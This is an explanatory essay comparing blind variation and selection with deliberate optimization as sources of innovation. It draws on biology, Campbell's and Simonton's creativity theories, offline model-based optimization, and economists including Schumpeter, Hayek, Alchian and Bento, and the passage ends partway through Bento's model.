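# Blind Variation and Selection versus Deliberate Optimization as Sources of Innovation

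## What is the difference between blind variation and deliberate optimization?

In blind variation and selection, candidates appear without regard to how well they will do, some test removes most of them, and the next round starts from the survivors. Biologists explain the wing and the eye this way. In deliberate optimization, an agent uses a model of the problem to predict which candidate will score best on a stated goal, and builds that one. An engineer does this when calculating the load on a bridge before ordering the steel. Most innovation in science and business combines the two processes. Scholars in several fields disagree about how much of it depends on wasteful trial and error, and about whether a capable enough planner could avoid the waste.

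### Variation, selection and retention

Evolutionary trial and error has three steps. Variation produces new candidates, such as mutations, hypotheses, designs or business plans. Selection is a test that only some candidates pass. Retention means keeping those and building on them. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates, such as a market, a laboratory test, a proof checker, a simulation or, in nature, survival in a particular environment.

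Bacteria attacked by a virus go through all three steps. A few cells carry a mutation that stops the virus from attaching to them, the virus kills the others, and the resistant cells multiply. In the early 1940s, biologists did not know whether the virus caused the resistance or the resistant cells existed before it arrived. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, recount how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück answered this question for one strain of *E. coli* in 1943. They grew many small cultures separately, added the virus only at the end, and counted the survivors. If the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of acquiring it, and the cultures would have similar counts. If the mutations happened earlier, during growth, the counts would depend on when they occurred. Over ten doublings, a mutation at the start leaves up to 1,024 resistant descendants,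 while one after the eighth doubling leaves four.

Many cultures had no resistant cells, while a few had hundreds. The variance in counts ranged from 40.8 to 3,498 among small cultures, compared with 3.8 to 27 among repeated samples from a single large culture. The resistance had therefore arisen before the virus was present to select for it.

New products go through the same steps. Firms bring them out, customers buy some and ignore others, and the firms whose products sell expand while rivals copy them. Beren (2026) notes in *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* that the great majority of new products fail, but the few that succeed move the economy forward.

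Blind variation and selection doesn't require life or a purpose. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, treat it as a general explanation of why one thing fits another, and apply it even to a growing crystal. Molecules drift in the solution with no bias towards the crystal, and those that happen to land on its surface in the right position stay there.

### What "blind" means

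Variation is blind when a candidate's chance of being produced does not depend on how good it will prove. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, takes a precise version from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *A* and *a* be two forms of a gene, and let *w* stand for fitness. Mutation towards *a* is directed only if

$$P(A \to a) > P(a \to A)$$

and this inequality holds *because* $w(a) > w(A)$. The inequality alone is not enough. Some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the rate, so some mutations are far likelier than others. They are still blind so long as their usefulness plays no part in making them likelier.

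A blind search therefore need not be random. Someone who tests every material in a storeroom in alphabetical order follows a strict rule but is still searching blind, because the alphabet has nothing to do with which material works. Simonton (2022) observes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that computer programs that imitate evolution usually get their blindness from random numbers, but that is one of several ways to get it. Blindness also doesn't imply a lack of ability, since even a very able chemist searches blind where chemistry offers no guidance.

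Even in biology, variation is not always clearly blind. *What is mutation?*, a review of work on microbes, describes how bacteria under stress raise their own mutation rate. This means mutation is regulated, but a higher overall rate does not by itself favour useful mutations. The bacterial immune system CRISPR-Cas is harder to classify, because it copies fragments of an invading virus into the cell's genome, so the virus that kills bacteria also shapes the new variant. About half of bacteria may have such a system. The strain in Luria and Delbrück's experiment had no working one, apparently by luck, and Greenspan and Kukan think the results would otherwise have been less clear-cut.

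Human inventors are rarely blind in the strict sense. When August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring, his knowledge of chemistry helped him both to produce the idea and to judge it. Kronfeldner calls this coupling, which means that the factors that will later select an idea already influence which ideas come up. Coupling can be weak or strong. Its degree is called sightedness, the extent to which correct prior knowledge of an idea's value brings about the idea.

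Simonton puts numbers on this. Let *p* be the probability that a person comes up with an idea straight away, *u* how useful the idea turns out to be, and *v* how well the person knew that usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Sightedness is then

$$s = puv.$$

Applying the quadratic formula to a quadratic equation has a *puv* score of 1, because the method comes to mind at once (*p* = 1), works (*u* = 1) and is known to work (*v* = 1). An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25. Simonton judges blindness by *v* alone, because *puv* can be low even when someone knows whether an idea works. For example, a modern chemist never proposes phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things. The idea's *puv* is close to zero, but the chemist isn't blind about it, because he or she already knows it is wrong.

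Scholars disagree about whether blindness has degrees. Kronfeldner, responding to earlier work by Simonton, argues that it does not, because "blind" in the biologists' sense means no coupling at all, and an absence of coupling cannot vary in degree. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, keeps the strict meaning for one end of a continuum and places human design somewhere along it. Dietrich compares this to rock climbing, where the first climber on a new route has to try moves without knowing which of them lead to the top, while the second climbs on a rope that already hangs from there. Much of the disagreement is about which cases the word "blind" should cover. Kronfeldner and Dietrich both accept that inventors have partial foresight, and a comparison of search methods needs only a scale of sightedness.

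### What deliberate optimization needs

Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament is an example of partial foresight. The requirements were clear and he had plenty of materials to try, but he had no model good enough to predict which materials would meet every requirement. When tested, a filament would often fail at least one of them, such as durability.

Deliberate optimization needs all three. The purest form of it is a branch of machine learning called offline model-based optimization, in which a program must propose a new design using only records of past designs and may not run any new tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, set the problem out formally. The options are a design space $\mathcal{X}$, which might contain every possible protein of a certain length. The goal is a function *f* that gives each design its true score, and the task is to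 find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x).$$

Since the program cannot consult *f*, it needs a stand-in. Engineers train a neural network $f_\phi$ on the old designs and their scores until its average squared error is small. Then they start from some design and change it step by step in whatever direction raises the predicted score:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla f_\phi(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last design in the sequence is the answer. No rejected prototypes pile up along the way, and that is a large saving where a single test may be a clinical trial.

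The weakness is in the model, because the steps lead away from the old designs into regions where the network had no training data and its errors can be large. A procedure that always moves towards higher predictions will tend to find designs that the model overrates, which Kim and colleagues call objective hacking. A model can also be accurate on average and still be a poor guide. If it scores 999 designs almost perfectly but wildly overrates one bad one, its average error is tiny, yet the optimizer picks the bad design. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that the aim is to identify the designs with the highest true scores rather than to predict every score closely, and proves tighter guarantees for models trained to rank designs.

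The usual remedy is what Kim and colleagues call online optimization. The program sends a few designs to the real evaluator, chosen because they look promising or because the model's predictions for them are uncertain, and retrains the model on the results. This combines prediction with trial. The goal can also cause problems. If a design must be both accurate and efficient to run, there may be no single best design, only a set in which improving one quality worsens the other, and somebody has to decide how much each matters.

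### Who runs the search

Whether variation is blind or directed is a separate question from whether one agent or many independent agents run the search, and all four combinations exist. People often confuse the two distinctions, treating "evolution" as blind and decentralized and "design" as directed and centralized.

| | Blind variation | Directed variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Many independent agents** | Natural selection | Entrepreneurs in a market |
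| **One agent** | An evolutionary algorithm | A planned laboratory |

In natural selection, the "agents" are organisms that reproduce separately, and nobody can call off a lineage that looks hopeless. An evolutionary algorithm uses the same mechanism under central control. A programmer writes the scoring rule, the computer mutates and recombines candidate solutions, and the rule determines which of them survive. The program has a stated goal, sometimes a very exact one, but it counts as blind variation because it has no model that predicts which mutation will help. Entrepreneurs do have models, in the sense that each has reasons to expect a product to sell, and each can act on those reasons without the others' consent. The staff of a planned laboratory have similar reasons, but one director with one budget decides which of them to act on.

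Some cases fall between the two. Kronfeldner mentions a painting program used by the artist William Latham. It is an evolutionary algorithm, but expert knowledge of aesthetics constrains it so heavily that it produces fewer radical variants and develops more steadily as a result. It can also be hard to count the agents. AlphaStar, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, trained a large population of separate players against one another in a league. Beren points out that they all existed within one centrally designed algorithm with one overall objective. Judged by who sets the goal and decides what continues, AlphaStar was a single agent with a lot of internal variety.

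Keeping the two distinctions apart matters most for markets. A founder who spends years on a product is exploring in a chosen direction, and Beren thinks such exploration gets much further than a random walk for the same effort. Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter, the economists best known for crediting competition with innovation, had people with knowledge and plans in mind. A market is therefore mostly directed search by many parties. A proof that foresight beats blind mutation compares the two columns of the table, so it doesn't show whether one agent with foresight does better than a thousand of them. Selection also still matters when agents have foresight. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) argues that culture evolves even though cultural variation is directed in various ways.

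Having many agents might make attempts more independent, meaning that one attempt's failure is little evidence of whether another will fail. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 10 percent. Similarly, a parasite that can infect one plant in a genetically identical field can probably infect the rest. Separate ownership does not guarantee independence, because rival firms often have the same idea at the same time and duplicate one another's work.

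### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The value of independence depends on what the searchers can know beforehand. At a roulette table, nobody knows where the ball will land, but everyone can list the possible outcomes and calculate the odds. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like this. A planner facing this kind of risk can calculate which projects to fund and how many.

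Deep uncertainty is a situation in which nobody can list the possible outcomes, or their probabilities, in advance. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it somewhat more broadly, as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the results. Deliberate optimization relies on a model, which the first two problems undermine, and a goal, which the third undermines. The Channel Tunnel between England and France is an example. Most of the early traffic studies left out competition from cheap airlines and the ferry companies' price cuts, so better calculations with the factors they did include would not have helped. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, the trains still carried fewer passengers than predicted.

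Under deep uncertainty, a single planner cannot be sure which mistakes its projects share. Firms, governments and research funders all face this problem on a modest scale. The extreme case is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Beren asks whether such an agency could get the benefits of many independent searchers through endogenous exploration, which it would generate internally, without independent rivals.

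On one view, a unified agent with enough computing power could simulate variants instead of building them and pursue many lines of work in parallel, including some it expects to fail. It could also avoid a market's duplicated effort and loss of knowledge about what has already been tried. On the other view, rivals supply something that no agent can produce for itself. All of an agent's internal projects rely on the same picture of the world and the same evaluators, so an error in either could close off a valuable path in every project at once, with no outsider to pursue it.

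## Is deliberate thought itself a form of trial and error?

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that a planner who tests ideas mentally before building anything is still using trial and error. He treated a scientist's hunch and an animal's learning as cases of the same process that produces new species. If he is right, better thinking reduces the number of trials and the effort each one takes, but learning something new still requires them.

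### Campbell's argument

The argument starts from the premise that someone who already knows an idea will work discovers nothing by trying it. A discovery has to go beyond existing knowledge, where nobody can tell in advance which ideas are good. Campbell, quoted by Kronfeldner, wrote that real gains come from explorations "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience". The searcher therefore has to produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep the ones that pass.

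This also answers an old puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, which asks how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Simonton explains in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that the searcher needs only to recognize a good answer when one turns up, not to know how to produce it on purpose.

People rarely solve problems by blind trial and error. A mechanic with a stalled car, for example, checks the most likely fault first. Campbell answered this objection by arguing that the mechanic's foresight is itself the stored result of earlier trials, by the mechanic or by others. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in holding that every non-blind action must have such an explanation. It presents this as a postulate, and nobody has traced all human foresight back to its sources.

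Campbell also had to explain how thought could be fast. Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, points out that a fully blind search would take so many trials that an animal facing a predator would die before finishing it. Campbell allowed for shortcuts, such as innate knowledge and rules of thumb, that confine the search to a small region. He claimed that earlier blind variation and selection had produced these shortcuts, and that using them still involves blind variation and selection.

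The claim about origins can be true even when the claim about operation is false. A chess program might get its settings by trial and error over millions of practice games, then choose each move by a fixed calculation that involves no trial and error. Heintz accepts the claim about origins for mental abilities that evolved, but doubts that it covers learned skills, because learning is probably not blind. He finds little support in cognitive psychology for the claim about operation. That claim matters more for a planner, who could inherit knowledge from other people's failures and then try to manage without further failures.

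### Tests that stand in for other tests

Campbell used the term "vicarious selector" for an internal test that replaces a trial in the world. Poisonous berries select among animals by killing those that eat them. An animal that finds the berries bitter spits them out, so the taste replaces the poison as the selector and does the animal much less harm. Evolution and Cognition (1997), a journal issue in Campbell's memory, extends this idea to learning in general. Natural selection has shaped pleasure and pain so that animals usually learn behaviour that helps them survive and reproduce.

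These selectors form what Campbell called a nested hierarchy. An animal without eyes finds the gap in a fence by bumping along it, one with eyes can look for the gap, and a person who remembers the fence can locate the gap without going there. Each step makes the search faster and safer. Principia Cybernetica Web describes how retained knowledge eliminates some candidates before they are tested against the environment. The selectors are themselves subject to selection, so a sense of taste that led animals towards poison would disappear as those animals died.

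A stand-in can be wrong, however. An artificial sweetener tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, which sweetness used to indicate. The same can happen with ideas. In his last paper, according to Evolution and Cognition, Campbell stressed that surviving a selection process does not justify a belief. Religious beliefs survive selection too, and some of the pressures within science favour keeping the scientific community together over finding the truth.

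The philosopher Karl Popper said that the advantage of internal tests is that they let our hypotheses die in our stead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a classification of minds around this remark in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A "Darwinian" creature has its behaviour fixed at birth and dies if that behaviour is bad. A "Skinnerian" creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries different actions and repeats those that bring rewards, which works unless its first mistake is fatal. A "Popperian" creature tries the actions in an inner model first. Dennett added "Gregorian" creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, which borrow tools for thinking from their culture, above all words, and so can run tests they could never have invented alone.

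People switch between testing ideas in their heads and testing them in the world. Simonton notes that an inventor works as a Popperian creature, testing ideas mentally, while the inner model is good enough, and goes back to trying things out when the model is missing or imprecise. People often run a trial in the world to decide between two inner models.

On this view, simulation still involves selection. An engineer who simulates a thousand wing shapes and keeps one is selecting among them, but the failures use up computing time instead of crashing aircraft. The simulator's rules also had to pass tests at some point.

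But a simulated search need not be blind. Simonton does not count a procedure as blind if each attempt corrects the error of the last one, as in algorithms that home in on a numerical answer. By that standard, changing a design step by step in whatever direction raises its predicted score is not blind either, at least inside the model. Trying the design outside the model is blind, because nobody yet knows whether the prediction was right. Deliberate thought can therefore involve testing without blind variation, which limits Campbell's claim about how shortcuts operate.

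### Simonton's formula for creativity

Campbell never defined creativity, and Simonton thinks this is one reason the debate has lasted so long. His own definition reuses the three quantities behind sightedness: initial probability *p*, final utility *u* and prior knowledge *v*. All three describe one person's state of mind. An idea is creative to the extent that it is original (1 − *p*), useful (*u*) and surprising (1 − *v*):

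$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v), \qquad s = puv.$$

Because the terms are multiplied, an idea that completely lacks one of these qualities scores zero. A bank safe made of soap bubbles would be original but useless, so its creativity would be zero.

A classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows how the formulas work. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie them together using objects in the room. Some lengthened one cord with an extension lead. A less obvious solution was to tie pliers to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. Both solutions worked, so *u* = 1. Suppose that for one participant the pliers had *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.1. Then

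$$c = 0.9 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.81, \qquad s = 0.1 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.01.$$

If the extension lead had *p* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.9, the two scores would swap. The numbers are invented for illustration, but Simonton contrasts the two solutions in the same way.

| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliers as a pendulum | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Extension lead | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
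| Educated guess | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The variable *v* is needed to distinguish a lucky guess from expertise. In both cases the idea comes at once and works, but only the expert knew beforehand that it would.

The formulas also limit how creative a sighted idea can be. For any values of *p*, *u* and *v*,

$$\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{s} \le 1,$$

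so an idea with a sightedness of 0.25 cannot have a creativity above 0.25. Simonton plotted 10,000 simulated combinations and found the pattern this implies. Highly sighted ideas all had low creativity, while blind ones ranged from worthless to excellent. Blindness doesn't make an idea good, and somebody still has to sort the blind ideas.

James Watson's work on DNA falls between the extremes. He used models to work out how its four bases pair, and in Simonton's account he knew that one of four possible arrangements had to be right. This gives each arrangement a *v* of about 0.25. Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases, would have narrowed the search further, but Watson did not use them. A palaeontologist digging at a site that may contain no fossils has much less information to guide the search.

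### Kronfeldner on guided ideas

Kronfeldner uses Kekulé's benzene ring to illustrate how knowledge guides new ideas, so that they are not blind in the biologists' sense. A few historical examples might not be enough to prove this, so Kronfeldner bases the general case on comparative studies of creative people, laboratory experiments and computer models. Experts usually do better than novices on problems that call for some creativity. In 1974 Campbell proposed replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the thinker doesn't know in advance whether an idea is worthwhile. Kekulé's idea was unjustified in this sense, even though his knowledge guided him to it. Kronfeldner accepts this version of the thesis but thinks it has very little content, because it rules out perfect foresight, which nobody believed in, and leaves open how people come up with ideas.

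Defenders of a closer parallel with biology have argued that evolution is guided too. Once an animal has half a wing, some later changes become more likely than others, just as a chemist's training makes some hypotheses more likely. Kronfeldner replies that past selection shaped the giraffe but did not produce the tree it feeds from. A chemist's knowledge, by contrast, is a product of past selection that both shapes new ideas and helps to select among them, so it can steer new ideas towards the ones that will pass.

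Another defence places the blind trials in the unconscious, where the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought ideas combined freely before the good ones surfaced. Kronfeldner cites experiments by the psychologist Colleen Seifert and colleagues that count against this. If unconscious trials continued during a break from a problem, longer breaks should have produced more insights, but they did not. Insight became considerably more likely when people had reached an impasse and then came across a chance clue. This explains sudden insight without unconscious trials, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

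Simonton answers that blindness has degrees. His example is that a person with 20/200 vision is legally blind, while one with 20/150 sees somewhat better. He also drops the parallel with Darwin, noting that the philosopher Alexander Bain described invention as trial and error in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. The reply is fair, but it leaves the theory with more to explain. Natural selection explains how good design can arise from variation that has no tendency towards it. If the variation is already partly guided, the guidance explains part of the result, and the theory must also explain where the guidance came from.

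Heintz finds the same coupling in how ideas spread. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and others later adopted it partly because it was useful in mechanics.

### Gabora on Picasso's sketches

Simonton looked for blind variation in Pablo Picasso's 45 numbered and dated sketches for his painting *Guernica*. He separated the individual figures into 79 images and asked people to arrange them in order of progress towards the finished work. Judged by the order they agreed on, the images did not progress steadily over time. Picasso tried and abandoned ideas, including a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Simonton took this backtracking as a sign that Picasso did not know in advance which sketches would be useful.

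*An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity* (Gabora, 2011) disputes both the evidence and the theory. Moving from one part of the painting to another can look like backtracking when it isn't, and other people may not judge similarity as Picasso did. The deeper objection is that each sketch changed what Picasso wanted from the next. Seeing the mother on the ladder, for example, would have altered his idea of the whole painting. Successive sketches therefore never face the same test, whereas rival variants in natural selection roughly do. Gabora concludes that creative people produce a few candidates intelligently rather than choosing among many blind ones, and that their understanding of the task changes as they work.

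Simonton replied that sketches accumulate, so the artist can go back and choose among them later, using notebooks to guard against faulty memory. Gabora answered that an artist who returns to a sketch is no longer looking for the same thing. A designer who is stuck on a chair design might go home, throw beanbags to a baby, and see the same drawing differently the next morning.

Gabora is persuasive on the narrower point that a sequence of sketches is not a population of organisms. This is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that Picasso had to make a sketch to find out whether it worked. A failed trial can also teach an artist what to look for. Because the goal can change in this way, a creative search cannot always be described as a search for the highest score on a fixed goal, which is a problem for deliberate optimization as well.

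### Is the theory true by definition?

If a discovery is by definition something nobody knew, then trivially nobody knew it in advance. In *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko concedes that the theory can be stated as a tautology, like "bachelors are unmarried". But he says it can also be stated in a form that evidence could contradict, and points to Campbell's bold claim that blind variation and selection lie behind "all genuine increases in knowledge".

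Simonton's formulas are open to the same objection, because *p* and *v* raise sightedness and lower creativity by definition. When he removed *v* from both formulas, sightedness and creativity were still opposed, since an original idea is still an improbable one. The result therefore doesn't depend on *v*, but it still follows from the definitions.

The empirical part of the theory is Simonton's prediction that people who don't know which ideas will work will produce many that fail, and that their best ideas will come at no particular point in the sequence. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first attempt, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity. He says a proper test needs a large, representative collection of well-documented cases, because single cases such as *Guernica* can illustrate the theory but not confirm it.

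Simonton has also withdrawn some of his earlier support for the theory. He once argued that the proportion of a creator's works that succeed stays constant over a career, and took this as evidence for blind variation. He now says finished works are the wrong thing to count, because each contains many ideas that have already survived selection. He also regrets equating "blind" with "random", which Campbell never did.

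Once blindness is a matter of degree, it is hard to deny the modest claim that the less a searcher knows about which candidates will work, the more of them need testing. Better knowledge reduces the number, as it could have done for Watson, but some testing is still needed where that knowledge is incomplete. The claim does not establish how many trials a given problem needs, or whether they must take place outside the searcher's head. Campbell's account fits a lone inventor as well as a market, so it cannot by itself show that independent rivals are necessary.

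### Improvement without understanding

Selection can also make up for everyone's lack of understanding. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019). In 14 chains of five people, participants moved weights along a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in the chain.

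The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding did not improve. Later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. A wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where its centre of mass lay at the start, but people tended to notice only one of these factors.

In a second set of 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels improved no faster. The theories were usually incomplete, and participants who inherited one tended to explore only the factor it mentioned, so they learned less about the other factor.

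The experiment shows that a design can improve without a correct theory, but it doesn't show that the variation was blind. The participants had reasons for moving the weights and could see which earlier wheels had done well. They also had only a few minutes with an unfamiliar object, whereas traditional craftspeople have years.

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who make and use powerful bows, how different features of a bow affect its performance (*The Role of Causal Knowledge in the Evolution of Traditional Technology*, 2021). The Hadza understood some of the mechanics well, but not all of them. Their knowledge can guide many choices about a bow, and where it is incomplete, a maker can still copy the bows that shoot well.

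## Why do economists credit competition with innovation?

One person or one workshop can use trial and error alone, so the case for independent rivals needs further premises. Economists have supplied several. Schumpeter argued that competition rewards people who overturn established products and methods. Hayek argued that it uncovers facts nobody could have listed beforehand. Armen Alchian argued that firms that happen to do the right thing survive competition, whether or not they know why they succeed. Each of these mechanisms would stop working under different conditions.

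### Schumpeter's two accounts

In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), Schumpeter separated inventing something from putting it to use. Entrepreneurs do the second by carrying out what he called new combinations, such as a new product, production method or source of supply. Established firms seldom introduce combinations that would displace their own business. For example, new firms, rather than stagecoach owners, generally built the railways. They often did so on credit, which let them hire labour and buy materials that older businesses were using.

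In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for the process by which new products and methods displace old ones. He thought the competition that matters comes from a new product or method that threatens a firm's existence, whereas economists of the time mostly studied price competition between firms selling similar goods. A group of small shops might avoid price competition for years, until a supermarket opens nearby. Even the threat of such an entrant can put pressure on a firm that has no current rivals.

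Schumpeter also argued that overoptimistic investors pay for the search for innovations, including the failures, because a few enormous profits attract far more money to untried ventures than the usual return would justify. By his figures, about half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s ran at a loss, made nothing, or earned so little that no one would have invested had they foreseen it. Many firms entered American car-making after about 1916, but most had disappeared by 1925, and three companies went on to make over 80 percent of sales. Schumpeter added that an economy that always makes the best use of its resources may still do worse in the long run than one that never does.

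In the same book, Schumpeter also argued for the other side. He traced much of the rise in living standards to large companies, and he defended patents, secrecy and even some price-fixing as protection for risky investments, comparing them to the brakes that allow cars to go faster. He predicted that large firms would make the entrepreneur obsolete because "innovation itself is being reduced to routine", with teams of specialists calculating what had once taken a flash of genius. In another passage, quoted in Essential Scholars (2022), he described progress as becoming "automated" and less dependent on individual initiative.

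People who think progress needs rivals can therefore cite Schumpeter on creative destruction, while people who expect planning to replace rivals can cite his prediction that innovation would become routine. Both ideas belong to one theory, in which entrepreneurs are necessary for as long as the future can't be calculated reliably. Many writers have instead supposed that he changed his mind after watching American corporate laboratories in the 1930s, but Langlois (2026) shows that the dates don't fit. The 1926 second edition of Schumpeter's 1911 book already says that the entrepreneur matters less as people learn to calculate more things reliably.

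Langlois thinks the prediction was wrong. Science can replace custom in some cases, such as Schumpeter's example of infection, which people failed to connect with epidemics for generations. But guessing what customers will want, or seeing how to recombine existing techniques, depends on local and often unspoken knowledge that science does not supply. Langlois accepts that many important ideas came from corporate laboratories, but does not think these laboratories drove most postwar growth.

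### Hayek's discovery procedure

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek (2002) argued that competition is valuable because it finds facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner, and he applied the same reasoning to markets. In textbook models of competition, costs, techniques and customers' wants are given. If anyone knew all of these, he said, competition would be a highly wasteful way of adjusting to them.

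The competitive process starts with prices, which people use to judge where to look for opportunities. If the price of cold storage rises in a port, the owner of an old warehouse with thick walls has a reason to consider using it for cold storage. Hayek thought that much useful knowledge is an ability to spot such opportunities once prices change, and that people could not have written this knowledge down for a planning office beforehand. The warehouse owner then acts on the idea, and profit or loss shows whether it fitted everyone else's plans. If it works, competitors have to copy it or lose business.

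The argument for competition depends on ignorance. Hayek said that competition matters only so far as its results are unpredictable and differ from what anyone could have aimed for. He accepted that an economy would produce more if all the knowledge anyone had, or could acquire, went into a single computer. But he claimed that no known method could achieve this, so it is fair to compare competition only with methods that people can actually use.

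A central planner lacks two kinds of facts. Some are known to people outside the planning office, and better communication could help the planner collect them. Others are not known to anyone until someone tries something, so better communication cannot supply them.

The condition also makes the gains hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of the possible discoveries and so nobody can say what share of them competition produced. Hayek noted that an experimenter could set up a case in which the observer knew all the facts, but he thought it would hardly be worth doing. He relied instead on the history of civilization, in which he thought societies that used competition had clearly done better. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because those societies also differ from others in their laws, trade and wealth.

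Hayek was too quick to dismiss experiments. In a series that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, each buyer knew only what the good was worth to them and each seller knew only what it cost them, while Smith knew all the figures. Prices usually moved close to the level Smith could calculate from those figures. The results support Hayek's claim that markets can use facts dispersed among many people, but they don't test whether markets find options the experimenter hasn't imagined.

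The lecture is also less about innovation than its reputation suggests. Hayek set aside competition's role in advancing technology and dealt mainly with facts such as which goods are scarce and who can supply them cheaply. He came closest to innovation when discussing poorer countries, where he thought new practices spread because a few people try them and others then have to follow. If the majority can stop those few from experimenting, nobody learns whether they were right. This argument applies to new technology too, and it depends as much on people being free to act without others' approval as it does on prices.

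### Selection among firms that do not optimize

Alchian assumed even less about the people involved. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he argued that a firm cannot follow the instruction "maximize profit" when each choice has a range of possible outcomes. It can only choose among these ranges and find out afterwards what it earned. The market selects firms by their realized profit, regardless of the reasoning behind their choices. A firm survives by covering its costs and doing better than its actual competitors, even if its policy is not the best possible.

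Alchian imagined motorists leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where cars will still be running the next day, even though the drivers on it got there by luck. If the stations moved to another road, the observer could predict that the running cars would be there instead. In the same way, economists can explain why surviving firms look sensible without assuming that anyone planned them that way.

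Alchian recognized that firms also plan, copy successful rivals, and adjust when results disappoint. Some improvements come from firms that try to copy a rival, fail, and accidentally produce something better. He also recognized that luck accounts for more of the rewards when uncertainty is greater. If a thousand firms each had an even chance of making a profit in any year, about one of them would make a profit ten years in a row by luck alone. Profit is therefore a noisy measure of how good a firm's policies are, and selection by profit is limited to policies that some firm has already tried.

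Selection of this kind has a lasting effect only if successful firms keep doing what made them successful. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter explained this persistence through routines, which are regular ways of doing something, such as a production method, a pricing rule or a policy on research spending. Routines persist because staff have learned them and adapted to one another's habits. A firm whose routines earn good profits expands, so those routines cover more of the industry. A firm with poor profits shrinks or starts looking for better routines, usually by trying something close to what it already does or by copying a competitor.

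| Step | Alchian | Nelson and Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Firms act differently, by plan or by chance | Firms search for new routines, often when profits disappoint |
| Selection | Firms that make losses disappear | Firms with profitable routines grow faster |
| Retention | Survivors carry on and others copy them | Routines persist inside the firm |

Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian", after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, because firms pass on what they learn and change more when they are in trouble. Variation among firms is therefore only partly blind. In Nelson and Winter's simulation of such firms, output, wages and capital followed paths broadly like the American record for 1909 to 1949, though no firm maximized anything. Standard models with optimizing firms can fit the same record, so the simulation shows that optimization isn't needed to explain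 it, but real firms may still have optimized.

Their idea of a routine also exposes a gap in Schumpeter's prediction. A company can make searching a predictable routine, for instance by giving its laboratory a fixed share of sales each year, but this doesn't make the results predictable.

### Bento's model of competing attempts

More competition gives each firm less reason to invest in an innovation if rivals will quickly take most of the profit from it. The economist Pedro Bento built a model to weigh this drawback against the benefit of more attempts at innovation. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Bento, 2007) sets out an early version in full.

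In each period, *N* firms pay a fixed cost to introduce a new production process. All of them start from the best process of the previous period, which has productivity *A*, and each multiplies it by a random number $h_i$:

$$A_i = A\,h_i, \qquad h_i \sim U(0, \lambda).$$

Every value of $h_i$ between 0 and $\lambda$ is equally likely, and a firm learns its value only after paying the entry cost. The most productive firm then takes the whole market by pricing at the second-best firm's cost. Firms keep entering until the expected profit falls to zero, so more firms enter when the entry cost is lower.

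What matters for growth is the best draw, and its expected value is

$$E[\max h_i] = \lambda\,\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

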